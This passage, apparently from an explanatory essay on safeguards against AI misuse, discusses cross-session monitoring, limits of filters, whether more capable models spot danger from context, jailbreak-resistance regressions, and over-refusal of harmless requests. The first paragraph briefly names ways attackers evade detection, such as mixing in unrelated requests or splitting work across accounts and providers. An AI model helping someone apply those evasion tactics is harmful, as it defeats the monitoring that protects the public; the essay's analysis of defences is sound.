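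*Magnet* proposes tracking the capabilities that a user accumulates across sessions. OpenAI uses automated systems to look for unsafe patterns across conversations. Some attacks may also be detectable early, because an agent often has to do something suspicious, such as obtaining passwords, before it finishes the harmful task. An attacker can respond by mixing in unrelated requests, or by spreading the work over several accounts and companies so that no provider sees enough of it to detect the attack.

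Glukhov and colleagues show that a filter can't guarantee safety while leaving a general model fully useful. Their result doesn't imply that filters are useless, and it doesn't measure how often real attackers would succeed. The researchers recommend treating misuse as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring alongside filters.

### Whether better models judge better

A model has a large advantage over a canary because it can assess the purpose of a request. Making a canary longer doesn't help it recognize an attack, but a more capable model may detect that a series of ordinary questions is leading toward a poisoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when the danger comes from the context instead of an explicit request, and that it also refuses fewer harmless requests. If this result holds outside OpenAI's own tests, it is progress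 on recognizing danger from context, which an exact check like a canary can't do.

Capability alone doesn't seem to improve safeguards. Davies attributes their improvement to effort and investment, and overall capability can't explain why the same model resists jailbreaks far better on biological misuse than on other harms. OpenAI also had to adjust the refusals of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, its most capable cybersecurity models at the time, after it noticed "regressions in jailbreak resistance" (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

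Some cases would remain hard even for a model with excellent judgment. A penetration tester and a burglar can ask the same question about a lock and give the same explanation. To tell them apart, a provider needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as proof of employment.
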